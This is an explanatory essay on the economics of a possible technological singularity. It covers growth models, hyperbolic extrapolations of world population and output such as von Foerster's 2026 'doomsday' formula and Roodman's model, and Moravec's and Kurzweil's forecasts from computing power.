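# Economic Arguments For and Against a Technological Singularity

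## What economists mean by a singularity, and the growth theory behind it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines change the world so fast that past experience is no longer a guide to the future. Economists who study the idea mostly ask the narrower question of whether machines could cause an economic singularity, in which economic growth rises far above any rate on record. Some economists and futurists think this could happen this century, once machines can do the work of labourers, researchers and managers. Others expect growth to continue at the modest pace of the past 150 years, or to slow down.

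### Three claims that share a word

People use "singularity" for three separate claims, and evidence for one of them may have little bearing on the others.

In the literal, mathematical sense, a finite-time singularity occurs when some quantity, such as world output, reaches infinity at a definite date. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of a simple curve that fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE and reaches infinity by 2047. He wrote the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and he lists infinite output among the objections to models of this kind.

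A more modest claim is that growth will reach some very high but finite rate. Davidson calls this explosive growth and defines it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, which is about ten times the recent pace. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) describes a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply, and uses 20 percent a year as the mark at which the acceleration becomes plain. Both thresholds are arbitrary. Some writers give no number and mean only that growth keeps accelerating.

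The remaining claim is that machines will surpass human intelligence in practically every field. This claim doesn't imply faster growth without a further economic argument. Nordhaus cites Herbert Simon, a computer science pioneer and leading economist, who wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, yet expected productivity to keep rising without any great acceleration. Nordhaus thinks Simon was wrong to combine the two views, since machines that could duplicate people would probably speed up productivity growth a lot.

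Very fast growth may not need superhuman machines either. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the economic models and concluded that the central question is whether machines become a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on their own. Robots of ordinary ability might be enough, if they were cheap enough and could help build more robots.

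### Where the word came from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam supplied the word "singularity" in *John von Neumann, 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence, without mentioning thinking machines or economic growth.

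The mathematician I. J. Good introduced machines into the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The passage describing the explosion leaves out the cost of building each new machine and the possibility that improvements get harder to find. Economists later put both into equations.

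Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied Ulam's word to Good's idea. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 magazine column as his first use of the word in print. His best-known statement of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, whether through computers, networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, the world would get "a glut of technical riches" that it never properly absorbed. An economy growing at 30 percent a year under ordinary human direction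 would therefore count as a singularity by Davidson's test but not by Vinge's.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Vinge also called the change "an exponential runaway", using the word exponential as most people do. To an economist, exponential growth is steady. It proceeds at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. The doubling time varies enormously from one case to another.

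| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 11 |
| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 95 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 706 |

An economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing 30 percent a year doubles in less than three. Davidson's shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) compares 30 percent growth with the record since 1900, over which the world economy has grown about 3 percent a year and doubled every 20 to 30 years.

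Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises, so that each doubling is faster than the last. Some superexponential paths end in a finite-time singularity and others do not. Suppose an economy's growth rate is always proportional to its size and starts at 2 percent a year:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = 0.02\,Y^2, \qquad Y(0) = 1$$

The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and so on. There are infinitely many doublings, but their times add up to only 50 years, so the equation gives no finite value for output in year 50. An economy whose growth rate climbs from 2 percent by a tenth of a percentage point each year is also superexponential, but after a century it is growing at 12 percent, and its output is finite at every future date. A single jump from 2 percent to a steady 30 percent would be explosive growth in Davidson's sense, even though growth after the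 jump would be exponential.

### The fact that growth theory has to explain

The modern record in the richest countries looks like the calm case. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, put US output per person, adjusted for inflation, at around 3,000 dollars in 1870 and more than 50,000 in 2014. That is nearly a 17-fold rise, at about 2 percent a year. The rate wobbled, with 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.5 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995. During the Great Depression output per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years, yet by 1939 it was passing its old peak. (World output has grown faster, at the 3 percent mentioned above, because it also includes population growth and poorer countries catching up.)

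Those years included electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. One could conclude that even major inventions do not make growth accelerate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that the economy may instead have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, AI might be the next in the series, and its contribution would be to keep growth from falling.

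Still, growth need not continue at the steady rate of the past 150 years. By the estimates Jones used, income per person in Western Europe and the United States grew by about 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, so growth has accelerated before. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) starts from the same steady record and calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would speed up growth.

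### A workshop with more machines and no more workers

The usual starting point for explaining steady growth is the model that Robert Solow published in 1956. It rests on a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common version is

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, computers, software) and $L$ is labour. $A$ is total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of all measured inputs combined. It rises when people find better methods and designs. The exponent $\alpha$ gives the effect of extra capital: if it is one third, 1 percent more capital yields a third of a percent more output. In a competitive economy $\alpha$ also equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital and not to workers. Trammell and Korinek put that share at about 33 percent today.

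If $\alpha$ is one third and a workshop with ten workers and ten machines makes a million dollars' worth of goods a year, ten more machines, with no more workers, raise output to 1.26 million. Another ten raise it to 1.44 million. Doubling the original output takes 80 machines in total, eight times the original number. Capital has diminishing returns because, as Davidson puts it, sooner or later all the workers have their hands full with the machines already there.

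Solow's model adds saving and wear. Each year the stock of capital changes by

$$\Delta K = sY - \delta K$$

where $s$ is the share of output that people invest and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out. Say a machine costs 100,000 dollars, the owner invests a fifth of output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. In the first year the owner buys two machines and scraps one, and output grows by about 3 percent. By the time there are 20 machines, the owner can afford two and a half new ones a year but has to replace two, and growth is below 1 percent. At about 28 machines the whole investment budget goes on replacements. Output stops at 1.41 million dollars and stays there.

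If the owner raises investment to 30 percent of output, growth still stops, but at a higher level of about 52 machines and 1.73 million dollars of output. Wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, while output and the investment drawn from it rise more slowly, so wear eventually offsets all new investment. This is why growth from capital alone fades in the model.

What keeps growth going is $A$. If better methods arrive every year, the extra output also pays for extra machines, and in the long run output per worker grows at

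$$g = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of total factor productivity. With $\alpha$ at one third, each 1 percent of productivity growth becomes 1.5 percent of growth in output per worker.

US data fit this rather well. Nordhaus reports that total factor productivity in private business grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, which implies just under 2 percent by the formula. Jones's accounting for 1948 to 2013 attributes to productivity the machines that it leads firms to buy. He found that productivity supplied 2.0 points of the 2.5 percent annual growth in output per hour, while more capital relative to output supplied 0.1 points. But nobody observes total factor productivity directly. Economists compute its growth as whatever output growth remains after they have counted the inputs, and an early practitioner, Moses Abramovitz, called it a measure of our ignorance.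 The basic Solow model takes the rate of technical progress as given, so it shows that ideas sustain growth but not why they have arrived at a rate that gives 2 percent.

### How easily machines replace workers

The workshop formula's most important assumption for the singularity debate is how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines. If every machine needs its own operator, an extra machine without one produces nothing, and the elasticity is zero. If machines run unattended and do exactly what workers do, it is infinite. The formula sets it at exactly one.

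Below one, each input stays essential. Above one they are good substitutes, and output can keep climbing on machines alone. The difference hardly shows at first. Here is the same workshop, still with ten workers, under three elasticities (output in millions of dollars a year):

| Machines | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
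| 80 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16.00 |
| Capital share at 1,000 machines | 0.5 percent | 33 percent | 83 percent |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 1.5 million dollars, however many machines are added. Workers become so scarce relative to machines that almost all the income goes to them. With an elasticity of 2, output has no limit, and a growing share of the income goes to the owner of the machines. An economist who saw only the first two rows would struggle to tell these workshops apart, which is a reason to be careful about predicting the long run from small changes in the present.

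Even an elasticity of 2 does not guarantee lasting growth. In that workshop, once machines are very numerous, each one brings in about 11,000 dollars a year. The owner reinvests a fifth of that, about 2,200 dollars, but wear on a 100,000-dollar machine costs 10,000 dollars a year, so growth eventually stops. If the price of a machine fell to 10,000 dollars, the same saving rate would keep output growing, at a pace that settles near 12 percent a year, without further inventions or extra workers.

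Actual economies do not look like this yet. Trammell and Korinek interpret the evidence as showing an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour no greater than one. They add that investment makes capital grow along with output, but labour does not, so labour limits output. Under these conditions, we would expect the constant growth rate and constant division of income between labour and capital that Nicholas Kaldor identified as regularities in 1957.

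Growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. According to the long-run formula, with the capital share at one third, output per worker could grow at 30 percent a year only if total factor productivity grew by 20 percent a year, about fifteen times its postwar average. Machines that did research might conceivably raise productivity growth. Machines that replaced workers would instead push the capital share towards one, and then even ordinary productivity growth would have outsized effects. Past growth, trends in computing, experience inside firms and the prices of financial assets all bear on whether either change is likely.

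## Extrapolating world output and population

The steady growth of the past 150 years is a small part of a longer record. Over the past ten thousand years, the world's population and economy have, on the whole, grown faster as they got bigger. Several researchers have fitted curves to this record and extended them forward, and the curves tend to reach infinity in the first half of the twenty-first century. The best known curve puts infinite world population at Friday, 13 November 2026, but actual population has not followed it.

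### Where the singular date comes from

The earlier example of an economy that reached infinity in 50 years made its growth rate proportional to its size. The link between size and growth may be weaker than that, though. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study for Open Philanthropy, allows for this by writing

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

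where $y$ is population or output and $s$ is a constant. Dividing by $y$ gives a growth rate of $s\,y^{B}$, so $B$ measures how strongly growth responds to size. If $B$ is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If $B$ is one, doubling the size doubles the growth rate. If $B$ is one half, doubling the size raises it by about 41 percent.

To solve the equation, collect the terms in $y$ on one side, which gives $y^{-(1+B)}\,dy = s\,dt$, and integrate from a starting size $y_0$ at time zero:

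$$y^{-B} = y_0^{-B} - sB\,t$$

When $B$ is positive, the right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it must eventually reach zero. It does so at

$$t_c = \frac{y_0^{-B}}{sB}$$

The left-hand side is one divided by a power of $y$, and that can only be zero if $y$ is infinite. So $t_c$ is the singular date. Rearranging gives the whole path:

$$y = \left[\,sB\,(t_c - t)\,\right]^{-1/B}$$

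Growth of this kind is hyperbolic (with $B$ at one, the graph is a hyperbola). The growth rate along the path is $1/[B(t_c-t)]$, which depends only on $B$ and the time remaining. It follows that if we know $B$ and today's growth rate, we know the date. For an economy now growing at 3 percent a year:

| $B$ | Years until infinity | Share of the remaining time that each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
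| 1 | 33 | 50 percent |
| 0.55 | 61 | 32 percent |
| 0.1 | 333 | 7 percent |

Any $B$ above zero produces a date, but a small $B$ puts it centuries away. A 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee has no such date. Roodman points out that population in Lee's model can follow an exponential of an exponential, which keeps speeding up but is finite at every moment.

### The population formula that ran out in 2026

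In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to world population. Most animals compete for food, so their populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can form coalitions because they can communicate, until humanity as a whole is like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play better, in which case the growth rate would rise with the number of people.

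They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that minimised the squared errors. The result was

$$N = \frac{1.79\times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.990}}$$

where $t$ is the year. The typical error was about 7 percent. In Roodman's notation $B$ is 1/0.99, so growth was almost exactly proportional to population. The figure 2026.87 falls on 13 November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, and the choice of day was partly a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, even when he answered hostile letters to the journal.

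Von Foerster and colleagues made a numerical error when they derived the constant that Roodman calls $s$ from their fitted constants. They obtained 5.5 × 10⁻¹², but their own equation gives about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². The error does not affect the projections, which do not use that number. The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

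| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The formula slightly underestimated world population in 1960 and kept underestimating it for more than thirty years. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Nautilus's summary of a retrospective essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, the formula was consistently more accurate than professional demographers' conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

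With its fitted constants, the formula overtook the actual population in about 1994. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says the actual population was still ahead that year, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it fell behind from around 1993. The fit then failed quickly, and for 1 January 2026 the formula gives 205 billion people, about 25 times the actual number. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported in November that the date had passed.

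The growth rate showed the formula failing much earlier than total population did. Under the formula, the growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which comes to 1.7 percent in 1968 and rises from there. Actual growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1 percent and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical companion to his study. Total population did not drop below the curve until the 1990s, about a quarter of a century after the peak, because unusually fast growth in the 1950s and 1960s had put it ahead.

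### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer, building on Lee's work, proposed a mechanism that could produce such a curve. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at the same time, unlike a plough. These ideas lead to better methods, which allow the same land to feed more people, who then have more ideas.

A stripped-down version of the model starts with

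$$Y = A\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

where $A$ is technology and $N$ is population. The exponent is below one because the land gets crowded, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Now suppose, as Thomas Malthus argued, that population grows until output per person is down to a subsistence level $c$. Then $N = (A/c)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, and a 1 percent improvement in technology raises population by $1/(1-\alpha)$ percent. Finally, suppose each person contributes equally to progress, so that technology grows at the rate $qN$, where $q$ is a constant. Population then grows at the rate

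$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{q}{1-\alpha}\,N$$

This is the hyperbolic equation with $B$ equal to one, very close to what von Foerster and colleagues had found.

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa together, had the densest population and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. We would expect this order if more people produce more ideas, and the comparison doesn't depend on the exact shape of a curve through prehistoric data. But it rests on a handful of cases, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

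Other mechanisms produce a similar curve. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) models people making new goods by combining existing ones. The number of goods grows slowly for a long time, then rises sharply and reaches infinity in finite time with probability one, if no good ever goes out of use. We therefore can't tell from a hyperbola in the data which feedback produced it, and the difference matters a lot when conditions change.

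What changed was the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries grow richer. In today's rich countries fertility has fallen since about 1880, while output per person has kept rising. In Kremer's model this cuts the link from output to people, because population no longer follows technology. If $N$ stops growing, technology grows at the constant rate $qN$, and output grows at the same rate. So removing one link turns the hyperbola into an ordinary exponential, with no change at all in how people produce ideas. (If ideas are also getting harder to find, growth slows further unless research effort keeps rising.)

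Davidson uses this to explain both parts of the record. For most of the past 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable inputs, so more output led to more of each and growth accelerated. Then people stopped having more children as they got richer, and growth at the frontier became steady. Slate Star Codex's blog essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) plots the time the world economy took to double and finds a nearly straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century.

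Von Foerster and colleagues urged the world to roughly halve the birth rate. According to SciTechDaily, the rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

### Growth in jumps

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials rather than a hyperbola. A faster exponential comes to dominate each time humanity moves to a new stage, from hunting to farming to industry. In Roodman's account of the model, all the growth processes were already present among our ape-like ancestors, but the faster ones started so small that they took most of history to become visible. The growth rate is roughly steady while one process dominates, and it jumps when a faster one takes over.

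In a 2008 essay on the economics of the singularity, Hanson put the doubling time of the economy at about 250,000 years under hunting, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry. The move to farming made growth nearly 300 times faster, and the move to industry made it another 60 times faster. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines able to replace human labour. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had earlier used a model of investment to suggest a move to a faster growth mode in roughly a century and a half.

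Steady growth since the nineteenth century counts against a smooth hyperbola but fits Hanson's scheme, in which an economy in the middle of a mode should grow steadily. The two approaches can still make similar predictions about the far future. Suppose each mode lasts for ten doublings and each new mode doubles a hundred times faster than the last. The industrial mode would take 150 years, the next a year and a half, and the one after that about five days, and the whole infinite series would end in less than 152 years. Roodman makes the general point that a cascade of such transitions would end in a singularity, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

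The pattern's obvious weakness is that it consists of two jumps, which differ in size by a factor of almost five. Two cases can suggest that a third jump is possible, but they provide very little evidence about when it would come or whether there is another mode to jump to.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman made the most careful attempt to fit a single accelerating process to the historical record. His main series gives gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 in 1990 dollars. It starts at $1.6 billion, an estimated 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

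Ordinary curve fitting treats each point's distance from the curve as an independent error. But a plague that kills a third of a continent also lowers output in the centuries that follow, and an early invention raises it. Roodman borrowed a method from the theory of financial options, in which random shocks arrive at every instant and affect later values. He added these shocks, and a constant term for depreciation and similar processes, to the hyperbolic growth rate $s\,y^B$. The fitted equation can generate thousands of alternative histories. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one of the twenty he plotted, and still has not exploded by 5000 CE in others.

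Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but his model makes it almost certain. His preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median simulated history reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never exploding is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports that the same model gives a 50 percent chance that annual growth will reach 30 percent by 2043.

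The value of $B$ fits reasonably well with older work. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found that from AD 1 to 1973 world output rose with the square of population, because income per person rose along with population. If population follows von Foerster's hyperbola and output follows the square of population, $B$ for output is about one half.

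The range of 16 years around 2047 understates the uncertainty. It accounts for the randomness of history and the imprecision of the estimates but, as Roodman notes, not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong structure, which is surely the source of most of the uncertainty here. The probability of 1 in 10⁶⁹ is also calculated on the assumption that the model is right.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data from before a given date, simulating forward, and finding where actual output fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, actual output should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile. The chance of this happening on any three given consecutive dates is one in a thousand, and Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The four percentiles since 1990 were all low,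 so recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

With the values he gives, his simple trend line, which ignores the shocks, implies that world output should have been growing by more than 6 percent a year in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of 3.7 percent a year. At that rate, and with the same $B$, the simple equation would have output reaching infinity near 2068, two decades later than the long trend implies.

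Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He notes that new inventions take time to spread, and that delays alone would keep output finite, though possibly enormous. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively, exhausted the resources and collapsed. He takes the fitted curve as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might spike or plunge, and he sees AI as the most plausible route to a new explosion.

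### What the ancient figures can support

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. Most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so researchers estimate early output mainly by multiplying population by a low and nearly constant income. The population figures are also rough. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose historical estimates many researchers use, wrote of their work on the earlier periods that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In an earlier draft of his technical paper, Roodman (2020) acknowledges that calling world output "observed" over such a span stretches the truth. His main series has no data between 10,000 BCE and 5000 BCE, and a curve through those two points will look smooth whatever happened in between.

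In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to its size. He found little support for it in several datasets, including archaeological ones. He thought the evidence showed that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but estimates for earlier periods were too unreliable to establish much else. A small number of step changes could explain the record about as well as a smooth curve.

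Other attempts to fit the data suggest he has a point, because they disagree about when the hyperbola begins. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, and a true hyperbola only from around 1700, with a singular year of 2030. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, praises the fit of von Foerster's formula from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century.

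*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2015) fits a longer hyperbola to world output, from AD 1000 to 1955. When $B$ is one, the reciprocal of output falls in a straight line, and Nielsen draws such a line through the data. If this fit is right, the Industrial Revolution did not alter the path of growth, which is hard to reconcile with Roodman's finding of a break. The method may partly explain the disagreement, because taking reciprocals squeezes the large recent values close to zero, where even big percentage errors are difficult to see. The figure for AD 1 is also 77 percent above Nielsen's curve.

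Estimates of $B$ vary as well. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong and found that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would put $B$ near one instead of 0.55. For an economy growing at 3 percent, raising $B$ from 0.55 to one shortens the projected time until output becomes infinite from 61 years to 33.

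Roodman replied in the comments under Garfinkel's post that it isn't important whether $B$ is exactly one. Any $B$ above zero gives accelerating growth and a singular date, so evidence against strict proportionality is not evidence against acceleration. He is right about the mathematics, and the post did sometimes blur the two claims. But his reply doesn't address the step changes. If growth rose in a few jumps for separate reasons, the fitted $B$ would still be positive, but it would not be evidence about growth in the next century. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, makes a weaker claim in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calling the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

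### The steady century and a half

The best data we have support the hyperbola least. In Roodman's figures, US output per person has grown at a steady rate since 1820. If size drives growth, that rate should have risen as the world's population became far larger and better educated.

Roodman argues that economists find it easier to explain accelerating growth than steady growth. Once people can invest in technology and labour, which Solow's model takes as given, growth is no longer steady. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double every input. Twice the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output is 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each input rises by four units over the next generation,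 from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. After another generation, output is 1,764.

He also notes that US population growth, which economists often propose as the ultimate source of steady growth, fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet growth per person hardly changed. He thinks that without a good theory of why growth has been steady, we can't rule out that the past two centuries are a pause in a longer acceleration. Earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation.

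This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats 2 percent growth as a law of nature, but it is less effective against the demographic explanation. Roodman's example works partly because higher output leads to more workers, and that link has been missing in rich countries for well over a century. Capital and technology might still be enough to make growth explode without it, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Extrapolating from past output can't settle whether they would be enough, because the link held for most of the period covered.

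The doomsday formula failed for the same reason. Its error was small over the two thousand years it covered, and its mathematics was sound, but Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for permanent ones. Extrapolation from other dates can fail in the same way. Birchenall writes that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic period would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Even people who accept the hyperbola disagree about what follows it. Korotayev, who finds very regular acceleration over billions of years of evolution and history, interprets the singular date as an inflection point, after which change slows.

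Growth rates have changed by large factors over the long record, so a forecast of 2 or 3 percent growth forever also needs an argument. Whether growth will accelerate again depends on whether some feedback can play the role that population once did. Davidson proposes AI, since a richer world could build more machines to produce ideas even while it has fewer children.

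## Extrapolating computing power and AI capability

Some futurists extrapolate computing power, which has grown much faster than any economy, to the point where a cheap machine can match a human brain. The dates they get are close to those from the output curves. The hardware trend has held up fairly well. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) expected economic growth to accelerate along with it, but so far it has not.

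### How the dates follow from the curves

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain. He started with the retina because computers could already do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The best supercomputers of 1998 managed a few times 10¹² and cost tens of millions of dollars. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec extended the trend in computing power and predicted that cheap machines would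 match the brain's power in the 2020s.

Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶, which is 200 times Moravec's figure. He then plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 machines from the 1890 US census onwards. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but these points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2000. His fitted curve, with $t$ as the year, is

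$$\text{calculations per second per \$1,000} = 10^{\,6\,\times\,3.4^{(t-1900)/100}\;-\;11}$$

The formula is a double exponential because its exponent also grows exponentially. Setting it equal to 2 × 10¹⁶ and solving for $t$ gives the time when $1,000 buys as much computing power as a human brain. Kurzweil's other dates come from the same calculation.

| Computing power | Year it costs $1,000 | Year it costs one cent |
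|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
| Ten billion human brains | 2049 | 2059 |

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. His growth curve is a double exponential, which is finite at every date, so it never reaches infinity. His *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside.

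Large errors in the brain estimate move these dates surprisingly little. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is 1,000 times too low delays the date by only ten years. (Kurzweil says nine, because his doublings speed up.)

His explanation for the curve is that better computers help engineers design better computers. In his model, computing power $V$ is proportional to engineers' knowledge $W$, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by $N$, the amount that people spend on it:

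$$V = aW, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = b\,N\,V$$

With constant spending, this gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential. (Kurzweil writes the solution with an exponent that rises only with the square of time, but his equations do give the faster curve, and that is the one he fits to the data.)

The model assumes that a given amount of computation always adds the same amount of knowledge, even though ideas may become harder to find. It also requires spending on computing to keep growing exponentially. That spending can grow faster than the economy only until computing takes up the whole budget. After that, the double exponential depends on fast economic growth, which Kurzweil wanted to derive from it.

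Nordhaus assembled a longer series, the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation since 1850, and reports that it fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012. A decline that fast would multiply computing per dollar by 4 × 10²³ over the 72 years, far more than the vertical scale of his graph could show. The graph is more consistent with computing per dollar rising by 53 percent a year, which means that costs fell by about 35 percent a year. At that rate, computing per dollar doubles every 20 months and grows by a factor of about 20 trillion over the period.

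Moravec's hardware forecast has been more accurate than Kurzweil's. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card sold for $1,600 in 2023, or a bit over $900 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second at ordinary precision and about 7 × 10¹⁴ at the low precision that suits neural networks. If one operation counts as one instruction, the card roughly matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, at about the time he predicted. Kurzweil's estimate is 30 to 240 times higher than the card's performance, although annual doubling would close that gap in only five to eight years.

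### What Kurzweil predicted for the economy

Kurzweil thought economists made the same mistake as people who expect technology to keep advancing at its present speed. He wrote that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. Starting from 3.5 percent in 2001, the rate he described as the Federal Reserve's speed limit, growth should have reached 7 percent by 2011 and 14 percent by 2021, and should pass Davidson's threshold of 30 percent in about 2032. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short, and calculated that stock prices would triple if investors accepted his view of the future.

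He had some evidence. US output per hour had grown by 1.6 percent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 percent a year after that, and it grew at a rate of 5.3 percent in one quarter of 2000. TCS Daily (2005), an online magazine, later quoted the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimate that output per hour grew by 3.8 percent a year from 2001 to 2004.

The boom did not last. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares the 2001 essay with US growth between 2002 and 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The recession that began in late 2007 was the deepest since the Great Depression.

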